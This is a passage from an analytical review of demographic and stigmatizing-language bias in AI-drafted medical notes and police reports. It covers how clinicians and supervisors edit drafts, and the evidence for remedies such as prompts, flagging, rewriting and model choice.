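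The same design would work for other documents. Care managers could read Rickman's paired summaries and decide how many hours of help each person needs, which would test whether understating women's needs reduces the care they receive. Prosecutors could make charging decisions from police reports that are identical except that one uses "fled" and the other uses "left".

Researchers could measure the loop by having a model summarize a chart, then adding a new visit and having the model summarize the chart again. They could repeat this ten times and estimate r by counting the slanted phrases that remain after each round.

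Only a randomized trial could show the effect on real patients. Adding stigmatizing language to charts would be unethical, but a hospital could test the effect of removing it. Software would flag summaries that contain such language, and clinicians would receive a neutral rewrite for a randomly chosen half of those patients and the original summary for the rest. The researchers would then compare pain treatment, tests and referrals between the two groups.

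Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 60% of patients with unchanged summaries received prompt pain relief, the trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among patients with rewritten summaries. If 2.5% of summaries contained stigmatizing language, the hospital would have to screen about 120,000 summaries to find enough patients. The health system that Beach and colleagues studied produced more than a million notes a year. Ensuring that the rewrites kept every fact would be harder. If they dropped any, the trial would again mix the effect of wording with the effect of missing information.

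## Does human review remove the bias?

Most safeguards for AI-drafted documents rely on a person to read, correct and sign the draft. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, tells customers that the note "ultimately belongs to the clinician", who remains responsible for interpretation and judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* likewise describes police drafts as requiring an officer's review. According to EFF, the police department in Anchorage, Alaska, expected officers to read each draft carefully, verify it and add what they saw but never said aloud. EFF also found that officers who use Draft One sign a statement that they have edited the report to match their recollection. California and Utah require similar signatures by law.

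Human review is sensible because the reviewer was usually present for the events the document describes. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case in which the tool Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the tool on an old case.

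That officer was looking for errors and had the footage. An Oklahoma City police sergeant interviewed by Fortune (2024) was relying more on memory. He called his draft "100% accurate", although it included a remark about a car's color that he didn't remember hearing. The remark may well have been on the recording, but he couldn't confirm that from memory.

Both examples concern facts. To find out whether reviewers also correct slanted wording, researchers have to compare drafts with the signed documents.

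### Stigmatizing terms before and after editing

The largest comparison comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose outpatient clinics tried two commercial AI scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. Zhou and colleagues matched 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed, and searched both for 251 stigmatizing terms. The share of sections with at least one of these terms rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the final notes.

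| | No listed term in final section | Listed term in final section |
|---|---|---|
| No listed term in draft | 48,016 | 4,074 |
| Listed term in draft | 2,371 | 11,836 |

McNemar's test asks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the sections that stayed in the same category and uses only the 6,445 that changed. If editing were equally likely to add and remove listed terms, about 3,222 sections would have gone each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

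(4,074 − 2,371)² / (4,074 + 2,371) = 1,703² / 6,445 ≈ 450.

If there were no real tendency in either direction, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test assumes that sections are independent, but the same clinicians wrote many of them. Even so, the result would remain significant unless this clustering inflated the variance more than a hundredfold. The increase is real but small, since the 1,703 extra sections are 2.6% of the total.

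The bottom row of the table is a better measure of how well review works as a safeguard. Of the 14,207 draft sections with a listed term, only 16.7% had none left when the clinician signed the note. Of the sections that started without a listed term, 7.8% gained one. Because there were almost four times as many of these, the number of sections with a listed term rose overall.

### Did clinicians make the notes worse?

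Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language, noting that clinicians often removed words such as "unpleasant" and "drunk" but added judgments of patients' behavior, such as "unreliable" and "poor historian". The counts for individual terms suggest a less damning explanation for most of the increase in such language.

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final sections | Change |
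|---|---|---|---|
| states | 360 | 1,674 | +1,314 |
| apparently | at most 38 | 1,148 | at least +1,110 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 | +417 |
| uncontrolled | 577 | 883 | +306 |
| declines | 169 | 447 | +278 |
| refused | at most 38 | 167 | at least +129 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 | −189 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 | −247 |
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 | −531 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 | +3,239 |

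"States" and "apparently" account for at least three-quarters of the net increase. Both words are ambiguous, which is a common problem with word lists. A clinician who writes "Apparently had a stroke in 2019" could be doubting the patient or warning the next doctor that nobody has seen the hospital records. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, found that the word "reports" became less common after clinicians at Irvine edited the notes. Some clinicians may have changed "reports" to "states", which would add a listed term but barely change the meaning.

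Other additions may have supplied facts that the draft lacked. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they added the severity of an illness and the options they had discussed, partly because insurers and courts look for them. A sentence recording that a patient declined a colonoscopy can protect the clinician and help the next one. If the scribe left it out, restoring it corrects an omission, but the word list counts it as added stigma. About three-fifths of the net increase in sections with listed terms came in the assessment and plan, where clinicians record both these decisions and their opinions of patients, so the location doesn't settle which explanation is right.

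Removing a listed term doesn't always improve the note either. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, describe edits that cut or rewrote phrases such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Cutting this phrase makes the note less stigmatizing by the word list, which includes "believes", but it also removes the patient's explanation of her own symptoms.

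The clearest evidence against clinicians comes from far fewer notes. They added "unreliable", "adamant", "nonadherence" and "poor historian" 48 times, fewer than once per thousand sections. They also added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. "Declined" would often have recorded the same decision more politely. These edits could harm patients, especially if later notes repeat the wording, but they explain little of the rise from 21.4% to 24.0%.

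A companion study of much the same notes found that clinicians inserted or rewrote about 46 words per section on average. Given the 7,253 listed terms they added, a rough calculation puts the rate at about 2.4 terms per 1,000 words of clinicians' text, compared with 1.5 in the model's drafts. Without "states" and "apparently", the rates are about 1.7 and 1.4. This suggests that the drafts were no more stigmatizing, by this crude measure, than what clinicians wrote themselves. It doesn't show that clinicians would describe the same facts more harshly, because they may have been adding material on more sensitive subjects than the scribe covered.

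### The drafts that clinicians threw away

Zhou and colleagues started with 98,331 pairs and excluded 32,034 because the final section was empty. Clinicians could choose which sections to use, so an empty section may mean that they rejected the draft, which would remove any listed terms in it, or that they never intended to use it. If listed terms were as common in the excluded drafts as in the rest, nearly 6,900 more sections with such terms never reached the record in that form, about four times the net increase of 1,703.

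The exclusion therefore matters a great deal for estimating how much of the AI's wording people keep out of records. It matters less for judging whether the final notes are better, because a clinician who rejects a section may write a replacement, which the comparison doesn't include.

Cho and colleagues seem to have counted discarded sections. They report that medical terms fell by 29% between draft and final text, while Zhou and colleagues found that final sections were slightly longer than drafts (209.5 words against 205.4). Cho and colleagues also had 6,832 sections of test results from one vendor's scribe. Zhou and colleagues had only 2,873 left after exclusions, although they covered two vendors. A reader of only one study could misjudge how heavily clinicians edit.

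### Editing and differences between groups

None of the Irvine results are broken down by the patient's race, sex or age, so they can't show whether review reduces demographic bias. Editing could even introduce it. Suppose that 21.4% of draft sections contain a listed term for both Black and White patients, and that clinicians remove the listed terms from one in six of those sections in each group. If they also add a term to 7.5% of clean sections about White patients and 9.5% of clean sections about Black patients, the rates in the signed notes will be about 23.7% for White patients and 25.3% for Black patients, even though the rates in the drafts were equal.

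Clinicians who know their patients might instead correct a model's stereotypes and narrow the gap. Irvine has the drafts, the final notes and presumably the patients' recorded demographics, so separating the two rates by group would be an easy next step. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not examine variation across patient groups.

### What clinicians look for

Clinicians mostly edit facts. Guo and colleagues read 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians from the same Irvine pilot and sorted them into 11 types, placing some edits in more than one. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to empathy, rapport or politeness, the closest type to correcting a demeaning phrase, appeared in 3.1%. The coders' agreement was only moderate, but the gap between these changes and the factual ones is too wide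 for coding disagreements to explain.

The interviews support the same conclusion. The 30 clinicians gave four main reasons for editing: accuracy, detail specific to their specialty, billing and legal requirements, and a professional style. Avoiding stigma wasn't among them, perhaps partly because the interview questions used examples of edits from the earlier research rather than examples of slanted wording. Editing for a professional style can also work against the patient. One clinician wanted "patient denies melena" where the draft said "black stool". "Denies" is standard in medical notes, but a patient reading it might think the doctor didn't believe her.

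Some of these edits could affect inclusion bias too. Social details, such as living arrangements or smoking, featured in 17.8% of the edits, and clinicians often shortened, moved or removed them. If a clinician cuts a long passage about a patient's trouble getting to appointments, the note may be less cluttered, but the next reader may think she missed them through carelessness. Nobody has reported whether clinicians cut such explanations equally often for different groups.

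How much protection a patient gets also depends on the clinician. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the drafts' vocabulary. Most (175) edited moderately and 28 edited heavily, but four accepted their drafts with essentially no changes, so the model's wording became final. The clinicians who do edit also differ about style. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to AI-drafted hospital summaries, separates changes that most clinicians would make from personal preferences, and its instructions class stylistic choices as preferences. Replacing "claims" with "says" could easily be classed as a preference too.

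### Adding doubt to a diagnosis

Clinicians pay more attention to certainty. The companion study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined 62,811 pairs of sections and concentrated on passages that clinicians had rewritten. Editing added hedging terms to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of them from 3,135 (McNemar's test statistic of about 350). Among sections with relevant changes, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain.

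Much of this increase comes from longer text. Hedging terms in the rewritten passages rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the passages also grew 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The rate per 1,000 words rose only from about 29 to 30. The list of hedging terms also contains 386 that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, and it includes ordinary words such as "or" and "if".

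Direct substitutions are better evidence. The most common was changing "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians did 71 times. The reverse isn't among the ten most common, so it happened at most 19 times. The interviews explain why. One clinician complained that the draft stated a diagnosis as definite after they had said "possibly". Another wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed.

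This kind of editing probably makes notes more honest. But "possible arthritis" expresses doubt about a diagnosis, while "apparently in pain" can express doubt about the patient, and counting hedges doesn't distinguish the two. If clinicians hedged more about women's illnesses than about men's with the same evidence, the notes would understate women's needs even though each hedge looked prudent. The hedging study didn't compare patient groups either, but it did find that specialties differed. Dermatologists' edits shifted most toward uncertainty and endocrinologists' toward certainty, so any comparison of patient groups would have to account for which specialists the patients saw.

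### The experiment with police supervisors

A police report usually gets a second review, from a supervisor who wasn't at the scene. Police1, a news site for police officers, argues that supervisors must be able to recognize AI-assisted reports, review them and answer for the results.

A 2026 experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues suggests that they can't do the first of these. The team recruited 92 officers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The officers evaluated 80 reports from an earlier randomized trial without being told which ones involved AI. Twenty of the reports had started as Draft One drafts, according to the ACLU. Several officers reviewed each report, producing 354 evaluations in all.

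The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports used AI. Their guesses had an AUC of 0.50, meaning they would rank a random AI-assisted report as more likely to involve AI than a random conventional one half the time.

They nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. These ratings measure perceived accuracy, not the number of errors. Accuracy was one of six qualities rated, and a Bonferroni correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083, so the accuracy result on its own is only suggestive. All six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if they were independent. They probably weren't, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The overall quality scores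 did not differ significantly. Axon's own blinded study had found higher ratings for AI-assisted reports on terminology and coherence.

The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in both groups. They were strict overall, rejecting nearly four reports in five, but they rejected the group they considered less accurate no more often than the other. If a quarter of the 354 evaluations were of AI-assisted reports, the true approval rates could still differ by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

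The ACLU takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI's polished prose. Adams and colleagues put more weight on the approvals. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for a tool that works only from a transcript, but approved them just as often. The approvals are more relevant to whether review works as a safeguard, because a supervisor's low opinion of a report doesn't protect a defendant if the supervisor signs it anyway.

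Adams and colleagues conclude that departments shouldn't rely on supervisors to detect AI use and should retrain them to judge quality differently. Requiring labels on AI-assisted reports would solve the detection problem, but supervisors would still need the footage or the officer's own notes to find what a report left out. The experiment shows how supervisors handle general weaknesses in AI-assisted reports but not how they handle racial bias, because it didn't compare reports about different groups of suspects.

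### The officer's memory as a check

The officer is the first reviewer and has the advantage of having been at the scene. That advantage may shrink as officers write less. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, wrote as little as 10% of a report's narrative. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams argues that people remember a report they wrote better than one they only read. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worries that officers will check drafts carefully at first and then grow complacent. His worst case is an officer who tells a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

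These are informed opinions, not measurements of police reports. Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes or dictation, have the software organize them, and then edit every sentence. This resembles the ACLU's suggested compromise and would give officers their own account to check the draft against, but it wouldn't remove any slant in that account.

### Reading one document at a time

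Even a careful reviewer would have trouble seeing demographic bias, because it is a difference between documents. In one of Rickman's pairs, the woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications", while the man's named the illnesses. A care manager checking the woman's summary would find nothing false in it. She might add the missing diagnoses or decide that the summary was merely brief. She would need the man's version to see the difference in treatment, and nobody generates that version outside an audit.

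A clinician could try to notice a pattern in her own notes over time. The 241 clinicians in Cho and colleagues' data averaged 144 encounters each with the scribe. At the rate in Himmelstein and colleagues' admission notes, a clinician would see stigmatizing language in three or four of those 144 notes. That is far too few to reveal a racial gap, and her patients would also differ in their illnesses. A department head who sees everyone's notes could do better, but would have to count the notes with stigmatizing language.

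A reviewer can still reduce a gap without ever noticing it. Suppose drafts leave out a fall in 8% of women's summaries and 5% of men's. If reviewers restore 60% of the missing falls for both, the rates drop to 3.2% and 2.0%, and the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.2. More generally,

gap after review = w(1 − r) − m(1 − s),

where w and m are the omission rates in women's and men's drafts, and r and s are the shares of those omissions that reviewers restore. If reviewers restored 60% of the men's missing falls but only 30% of the women's, perhaps because they also assumed that the women were coping, the gap would widen to 3.6 points.

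Review helps most with errors that a reviewer can recognize in a single document, provided she knows the facts and corrects such errors equally for everyone. It helps least when each version is acceptable by itself, as with "is unable to wash" and "requires some assistance with washing". Telling reviewers to watch for bias might lead them to correct more stigmatizing words, but it doesn't give them the other person's document to compare.

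### An experiment on reviewers

Testing whether human review removes the bias requires an experiment in which the researchers know what is wrong with each draft. Clinicians would watch recorded visits, performed from the same scripts by actors of different races and sexes, and then edit an AI-drafted record of each visit. The researchers would remove one fact from every draft and insert one slanted word. Each clinician would see only one version of any script, chosen at random. Comparing the edits would show whether clinicians restore facts and soften wording equally for each group. A further set of drafts without these changes would show what clinicians add on their own.

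If 100 clinicians each edited 40 drafts, 20 about each of two groups, and restored about half of the missing facts, the experiment could detect a difference between the groups of roughly 4 to 5 percentage points in the share restored. It should also include drafts in which the model treats the groups differently. After the editing, the researchers would give half of the clinicians a one-page count of omissions by group, then ask all of them whether the tool had favored any group. If only the clinicians who saw the counts could tell, hospitals would have good reason to give reviewers regular counts as well as individual drafts.

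Police supervisors could take part in a similar test. Each would read reports in which the suspect's race varied and some reports used "fled" where the footage supported only "left". Half the supervisors would have the footage. The main result would be how often they sent the slanted reports back, and whether they did so as often for Black suspects as for White ones.

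## Do prompts, training or a different model reduce the bias?

A hospital or software company can also try to reduce bias before anyone signs the document. It can change the model's instructions, hide the person's identity, add software that checks the wording, retrain the model or use a different one. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly on exam questions and invented patients, so there is little evidence about notes from real visits.

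### Prompts that change the wording

A developer can add a sentence to the prompt asking for "person with alcohol use disorder" instead of "alcoholic". This takes little effort and seems to reduce stigmatizing language in answers to general questions about addiction. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes 2025 research in which 14 models answered 60 questions about alcohol and drug use. Physicians found stigmatizing language in 35.4% of the ordinary answers and in 6.3% of those written with extra instructions. The hospital group calls this an 88% reduction in likelihood, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The share of answers containing stigmatizing language fell by 82%.

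Notes are probably harder to clean up. According to the review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, the models in this research were especially likely to use labels such as "addict" when the question contained them. A scribe's transcript contains such a label whenever a patient says "I'm an alcoholic". Changing it to "alcohol use disorder" would turn the patient's description of himself into a diagnosis nobody had made.

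Addiction terms are also a small part of the problem, making up about 3% of the listed terms that Zhou and colleagues counted in AI drafts, even when every use of "habit" is included. No one seems to have published a test of whether a prompt reduces doubting words such as "claims" in scribes' notes.

Of the 24 studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed, seven tried a remedy, and six of those reported smaller disparities. Judging by the review's table, however, none of the seven tested whether a remedy made documents about real patients fairer. Three adjusted small, older models that mostly classify text or fill in missing words. The other four changed the prompts given to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for example to make invented patients more diverse or to supply context that a question had lacked.

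### Prompts that ask for fairness

Some prompts tell the model how to treat people rather than which words to use. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* tested one such prompt on two small Gemma 2 models. The models read hospital summaries and pain cases in versions with a Black or a White patient and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse. Adding "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" significantly narrowed the racial difference in four of five tests. In the cocaine test, the prompt overcorrected, and the model leaned toward "yes" for White patients. The study measured how strongly the models leaned toward each answer, so some shifts may not have changed an answer.

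A vaguer request for fairness can backfire. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models medical exam questions and added one sentence asking them to attend to equity. The share of answers that mentioned a demographic trait that was not in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Neutral sentences of similar length had far less effect, so the request for equity caused the increase. The share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the request was phrased.

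Most of these additions were general remarks about populations, and many were accurate. But 0.71% of the answers attached an invented trait to the patient, which would be a serious error in a medical record. In 2.4% of answers, the addition changed the chosen option, nearly always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so some of those switches must have been between two wrong options, or improvements elsewhere offset them. A scribe with a full transcript may add less than a model answering an exam question, but a hospital should check this before putting "consider health equity" in its prompt.

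Fairness prompts can also narrow a gap by making results worse for the group that was doing better. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more errors on average with the patient voices than with the clinician's. In one case the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," but eight of 11 models chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations.

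Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke closed 14% of the accuracy gap, but mainly because accuracy on the clinician's versions fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by only 0.1 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning closed 22% of the gap and did improve accuracy on the patients' accounts.

### Prompts that change which facts go in

None of these prompts specifies which facts to include, so they can't be expected to restore the missing mentions of Mrs. Hall's falls. The obvious remedy for inclusion bias is a form with a field for each kind of fact.

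Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the account as either a fixed form or a paragraph of clinical prose before answering. Another model then estimated how many of the account's facts the rewritten version kept.

| Format | Clinician's voice | Patient under financial strain | Patient who talks about family and tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Clinical prose | 96% | 84% | 81% |

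The form reduced the largest gap between voices from 15 points to 8, but it lost more facts for every voice. It had no field for home remedies or exposures, so a form with those fields might work better.

The bottom row is worrying in its own right, because much of a scribe's work is turning patients' accounts into clinical prose. The accounts that sounded least like a textbook lost the most facts. They were also more than twice as long as the clinician's, which may explain part of the difference, and no clinician checked the estimates.

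A prompt could specify the important facts to include, for example "state every fall, every diagnosis and every task the person cannot do alone". Rickman's paired care records would be good data for testing this, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Removing identity from the input

Software can delete names and labels before the text reaches the model, to prevent it from treating patients differently because of their race or sex. However, the remaining details often reveal what the software deleted.

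*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) gives an example of a 35-year-old who wants genetic counseling before having a child. The software masked the patient's sex, but the next sentence began "Her younger brother". A heavier mask also removed "her" and "brother", but the clinician needs to know that the relative is a sibling. The brother's diet suggests phenylketonuria, a disease that requires a faulty gene copy from each parent. If both parents are healthy carriers, on average a quarter of their children have the disease, half carry one faulty copy and a quarter carry none. A healthy sibling of someone with the disease therefore has a two-in-three chance of being a carrier. A cousin's risk is much lower, so a reader who sees only "younger [REDACTED]" can't work out the patient's risk.

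Race is also hard to remove from medical notes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, only 4.3% of hospital summaries mentioned race, but one feature of the larger Gemma model's internal activity ranked a random Black patient's summary above a random White patient's 72% of the time. Some of that accuracy presumably came from the few explicit mentions, but the feature also responded to medical conditions. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) deleted racial terms from nurses' notes and, at one hospital, also deleted neighborhoods and area codes. The notes still differed detectably by race, and the differences affected models' recommendations.

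Deleting a patient's age or sex can do more harm than good. Age affects drug doses and what counts as a normal test result, and sex affects which diagnoses are possible. In Singh and colleagues' data, each retelling that didn't give the age in figures added about 2 points to the accuracy gap.

A sensible compromise is to keep age and sex in the prompt but leave out race unless it came up in the visit for a medical reason. This would stop a model from reacting to a race label in the patient's file, but it could still react to a name, a dialect or a neighborhood mentioned aloud.

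*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Axon's software asks the officer for the type of incident and the severity of the charge but passes neither to the model. That should keep the word "felony" from influencing the narrative, unless someone says it on the recording. The prompt also contains safety instructions, but Axon's comparison was with reports written entirely by officers, so it doesn't show how much those instructions help. Measuring that would require drafts made from the same audio without them.

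### Flagging phrases before signature

A program can underline stigmatizing phrases and suggest alternatives, but leave the decision to the writer. Drexel University's *AI Can Help Us Choose Words More Carefully When Talking About Addiction* compares one such tool to a spell checker. Its developers built it for online forums, but the same approach could work in medical records.

The check should run when the clinician signs. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 77% of the listed terms that clinicians added went into sections whose drafts contained none of these terms, so checking only the drafts would have missed them.

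The main design problem is how often to interrupt clinicians with warnings. Zhou and colleagues' full list would flag nearly a quarter of the final sections, often for a harmless word like "control", and clinicians would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. A short list of "refused", "refuses", "unreliable", "adamant", "nonadherence" and "poor historian" would have caught 176 of the clinicians' additions, or about one for every 380 sections. That is rare enough for clinicians to take the warnings seriously, but the short list would miss phrases that are insulting only in context.

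A trained classifier can judge context, but the one Landi and colleagues built was much less accurate at a second hospital. Better detection also doesn't guarantee better notes. There seems to be no published trial of whether clinicians who see a flagged sentence improve it, ignore the warning or delete the fact it reports.

### Rewriting and what it can erase

A tool can also rewrite the phrase itself. Huang and colleagues' experiment on nine models included pairs of slanted and neutral sentences written by experts on medical stigma. These examples from the sickle cell notes show how a careful rewrite can change the facts.

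| Slanted version | Neutral version | What happens to the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "refused exchange transfusions" | "chosen not to receive exchange transfusions" | The refusal remains |
| "refuses to wear his oxygen mask" | "not tolerating the oxygen mask" | The refusal becomes a physical difficulty |
| "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "Frequently" becomes "sometimes", and running out early disappears |
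| "has been cussing at nurse" | "seems distressed" | The behavior disappears |

A patient who can't bear the mask may need a different one, while a patient who refuses it may need an explanation or may be making an informed choice. A rewriting tool can safely change "refused" to "declined", but it shouldn't add a reason that isn't in the source.

For each of the four conditions, Huang and colleagues had the model most affected by slanted language rewrite the note, then choose a treatment from its own version. They gave it definitions of doubt, blame and demeaning language and told it to keep every clinical fact and add nothing. Rewriting helped less than having the model reason at length about the original note. The benefit of reasoning shrank as the number of slanted sentences grew, and it nearly vanished in the cirrhosis notes. Neither method much improved the models' stated attitudes toward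 patients.

The team concludes that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language. They may, but missing information could also explain the result. The slanted notes omitted some facts, such as the number of pain crises in the sickle cell case, and a model that followed the instruction to add nothing could not restore them even if it recognized the slant.

This could also explain why rewriting worked better for Singh and colleagues. Their retellings kept all the original facts, so the models could recover them. When a model restated the patient's account as a clinician would and then answered from its own version, the accuracy gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. Accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. Part of the gain came from giving the model the original exam question along with its rewrite.

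The rewrites also contained invented details. Among the rewritten patients' accounts, 34% included a numerical age that the patient had not given, typically eight years off. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, test result or dose that wasn't in the original account. Singh and colleagues warn that such rewrites must not replace patients' own words in a clinical record. For a signed note, a tool that suggests changes one phrase at a time looks safer than one that rewrites the whole text.

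### Training and editing the model

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of training text affects bias. They trained three model designs from scratch on each of three equally sized collections, one of medical literature and two of general web text. The nine models were then given the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people of different sexes and ethnicities, and software rated the tone of their completions.

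In sentences about ethnic groups, the models trained on medical literature were generally more neutral in tone than Wikipedia. Their tone for men and women didn't differ significantly from Wikipedia's. Because the models' designs and the amount of training text were matched, this is fairly good evidence that training text affects tone. It is weak evidence about medical documents, since the sentences described people such as actors and the test didn't measure which facts the models included. A model that matches Wikipedia may also still treat groups differently, because Wikipedia's own sentences were negative in tone for 4.4% of men and 2.9% of women.

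Extra medical training can have side effects. One of the two medical models in Singh and colleagues' study had the second-largest accuracy gap of the 12 models. The other, OpenBioLLM, often failed to follow the instructions for rewriting a case, and only 23% of its answers after rewriting were usable. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to avoid stereotypes would need to check that it still followed the rest of the prompt.

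Developers can also suppress a feature inside a finished model. The study of Gemma 2 suppressed the feature linked to Black patients and compared the result with the effect of an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The models overrepresented Black patients in all three conditions.

| Condition of the invented patients | Black patients before | With the prompt | With the feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
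| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Suppression worked better than the prompt for all three. But when the models answered questions about real patients' summaries, suppressing several race-related features hardly changed anything, and the prompt usually worked better. In a real summary, race may be linked to so many clinical details that suppressing a few features isn't enough. A hospital that used a commercial scribe would also need its vendor to suppress the features.

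### Choosing a different model

Model choice is the only one of these remedies that a study has tested on matched pairs of realistic documents. Rickman found that Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often than women's, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Switching from Gemma to Llama 3 would therefore have removed the measured gap without a new prompt or software.

Knowing which model to buy is harder, because newer models aren't reliably less biased. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black patients more than the older GPT-4 did. Among the 12 models Singh and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more accurate, but size had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the gap between voices. They could have missed a modest benefit of size, since they tested so few models and none had more than 24 billion parameters.

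The most capable models can be worse on some measures. In Mardian and Liu's test, the equity prompt led the leading commercial models to bring up unstated traits in 49% of answers, compared with 19% for models fine-tuned on medicine. Mardian and Liu suggest that the rate depends partly on how well a model follows instructions, so models that follow them better may bring up these traits more often.

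The ranking of models also depends on what is measured. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, slanted notes changed treatment choices least for GLM, but changed stated attitudes toward patients least for Claude. A hospital therefore has to audit the kinds of documents it plans to produce, with the settings it plans to use, as Young and Matthews recommend.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Strength of evidence | Known cost |
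|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for respectful wording | Stigmatizing language | Good for answers about addiction, none found for scribes' notes | Can turn a patient's own words into a diagnosis |
| Prompt to ignore race or manner of speaking | Demographic bias | Mixed, from questions about cases | Can overcorrect or make results worse for the better-served group |
| General equity prompt | Demographic bias | Good evidence of a side effect, none found of a benefit for documents | Adds traits nobody stated |
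| Fixed form | Inclusion bias | Weak, from one study of exam cases | Loses more facts from everyone |
| Removing identity | Demographic bias | Weak, because other details reveal identity | Can delete facts that clinicians need |
| Flags before signature | Stigmatizing language | Fair for detection, none found for effect on signed notes | Too many warnings, and clinicians may delete facts |
| Automatic rewriting | Stylistic bias | Mixed | Loses some facts and invents others |
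| Different training text | Tone toward groups | Weak for documents | Expensive, and extra training can harm other skills |
| Suppressing internal features | Racial associations | Fair for invented patients, poor for real summaries | Requires access to the model |
| Different model | Inclusion and linguistic bias | Fair, from care summaries by older models | A new audit for each model and version |

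These ratings come from different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show which remedy is best. A fair comparison would apply every remedy to the same inputs, such as 500 scripted visits with 20 key facts each, in versions that differ only in the patient's identity. One set of drafts would use the ordinary prompt. Another would add a harmless sentence of the same length as the fairness instruction, to test whether adding any text has an effect. The remaining sets would each use one remedy. For care summaries, researchers could use the invented hospital records and sex-swap method that Poulett and colleagues released.

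Readers who didn't know which remedy had produced a draft would count missing facts, invented facts and stigmatizing phrases. The researchers would have to publish each group's rates as well as the gap, because a gap can close when everyone's notes get worse. If scribes omitted about 20% of the facts, this design could detect a remedy that narrowed the gap between groups by a little over 2 percentage points. That calculation treats omissions as independent, but clustering within visits would make the trial less sensitive, and matching the versions of each script would make it more sensitive.

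The best one or two remedies would then need a trial in clinics, because clinicians' edits can undo an improvement in the drafts. Such trials are practical: Zhou and colleagues cite two randomized trials of AI scribes published in 2025. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to a better prompt, flags before signature, both, or neither. Randomizing clinicians rather than visits matters because a clinician who has seen the flags for a week may write differently even when the flags are off. The main outcome would be the signed notes, which researchers would check against recordings of the visits to see whether real refusals were still documented.
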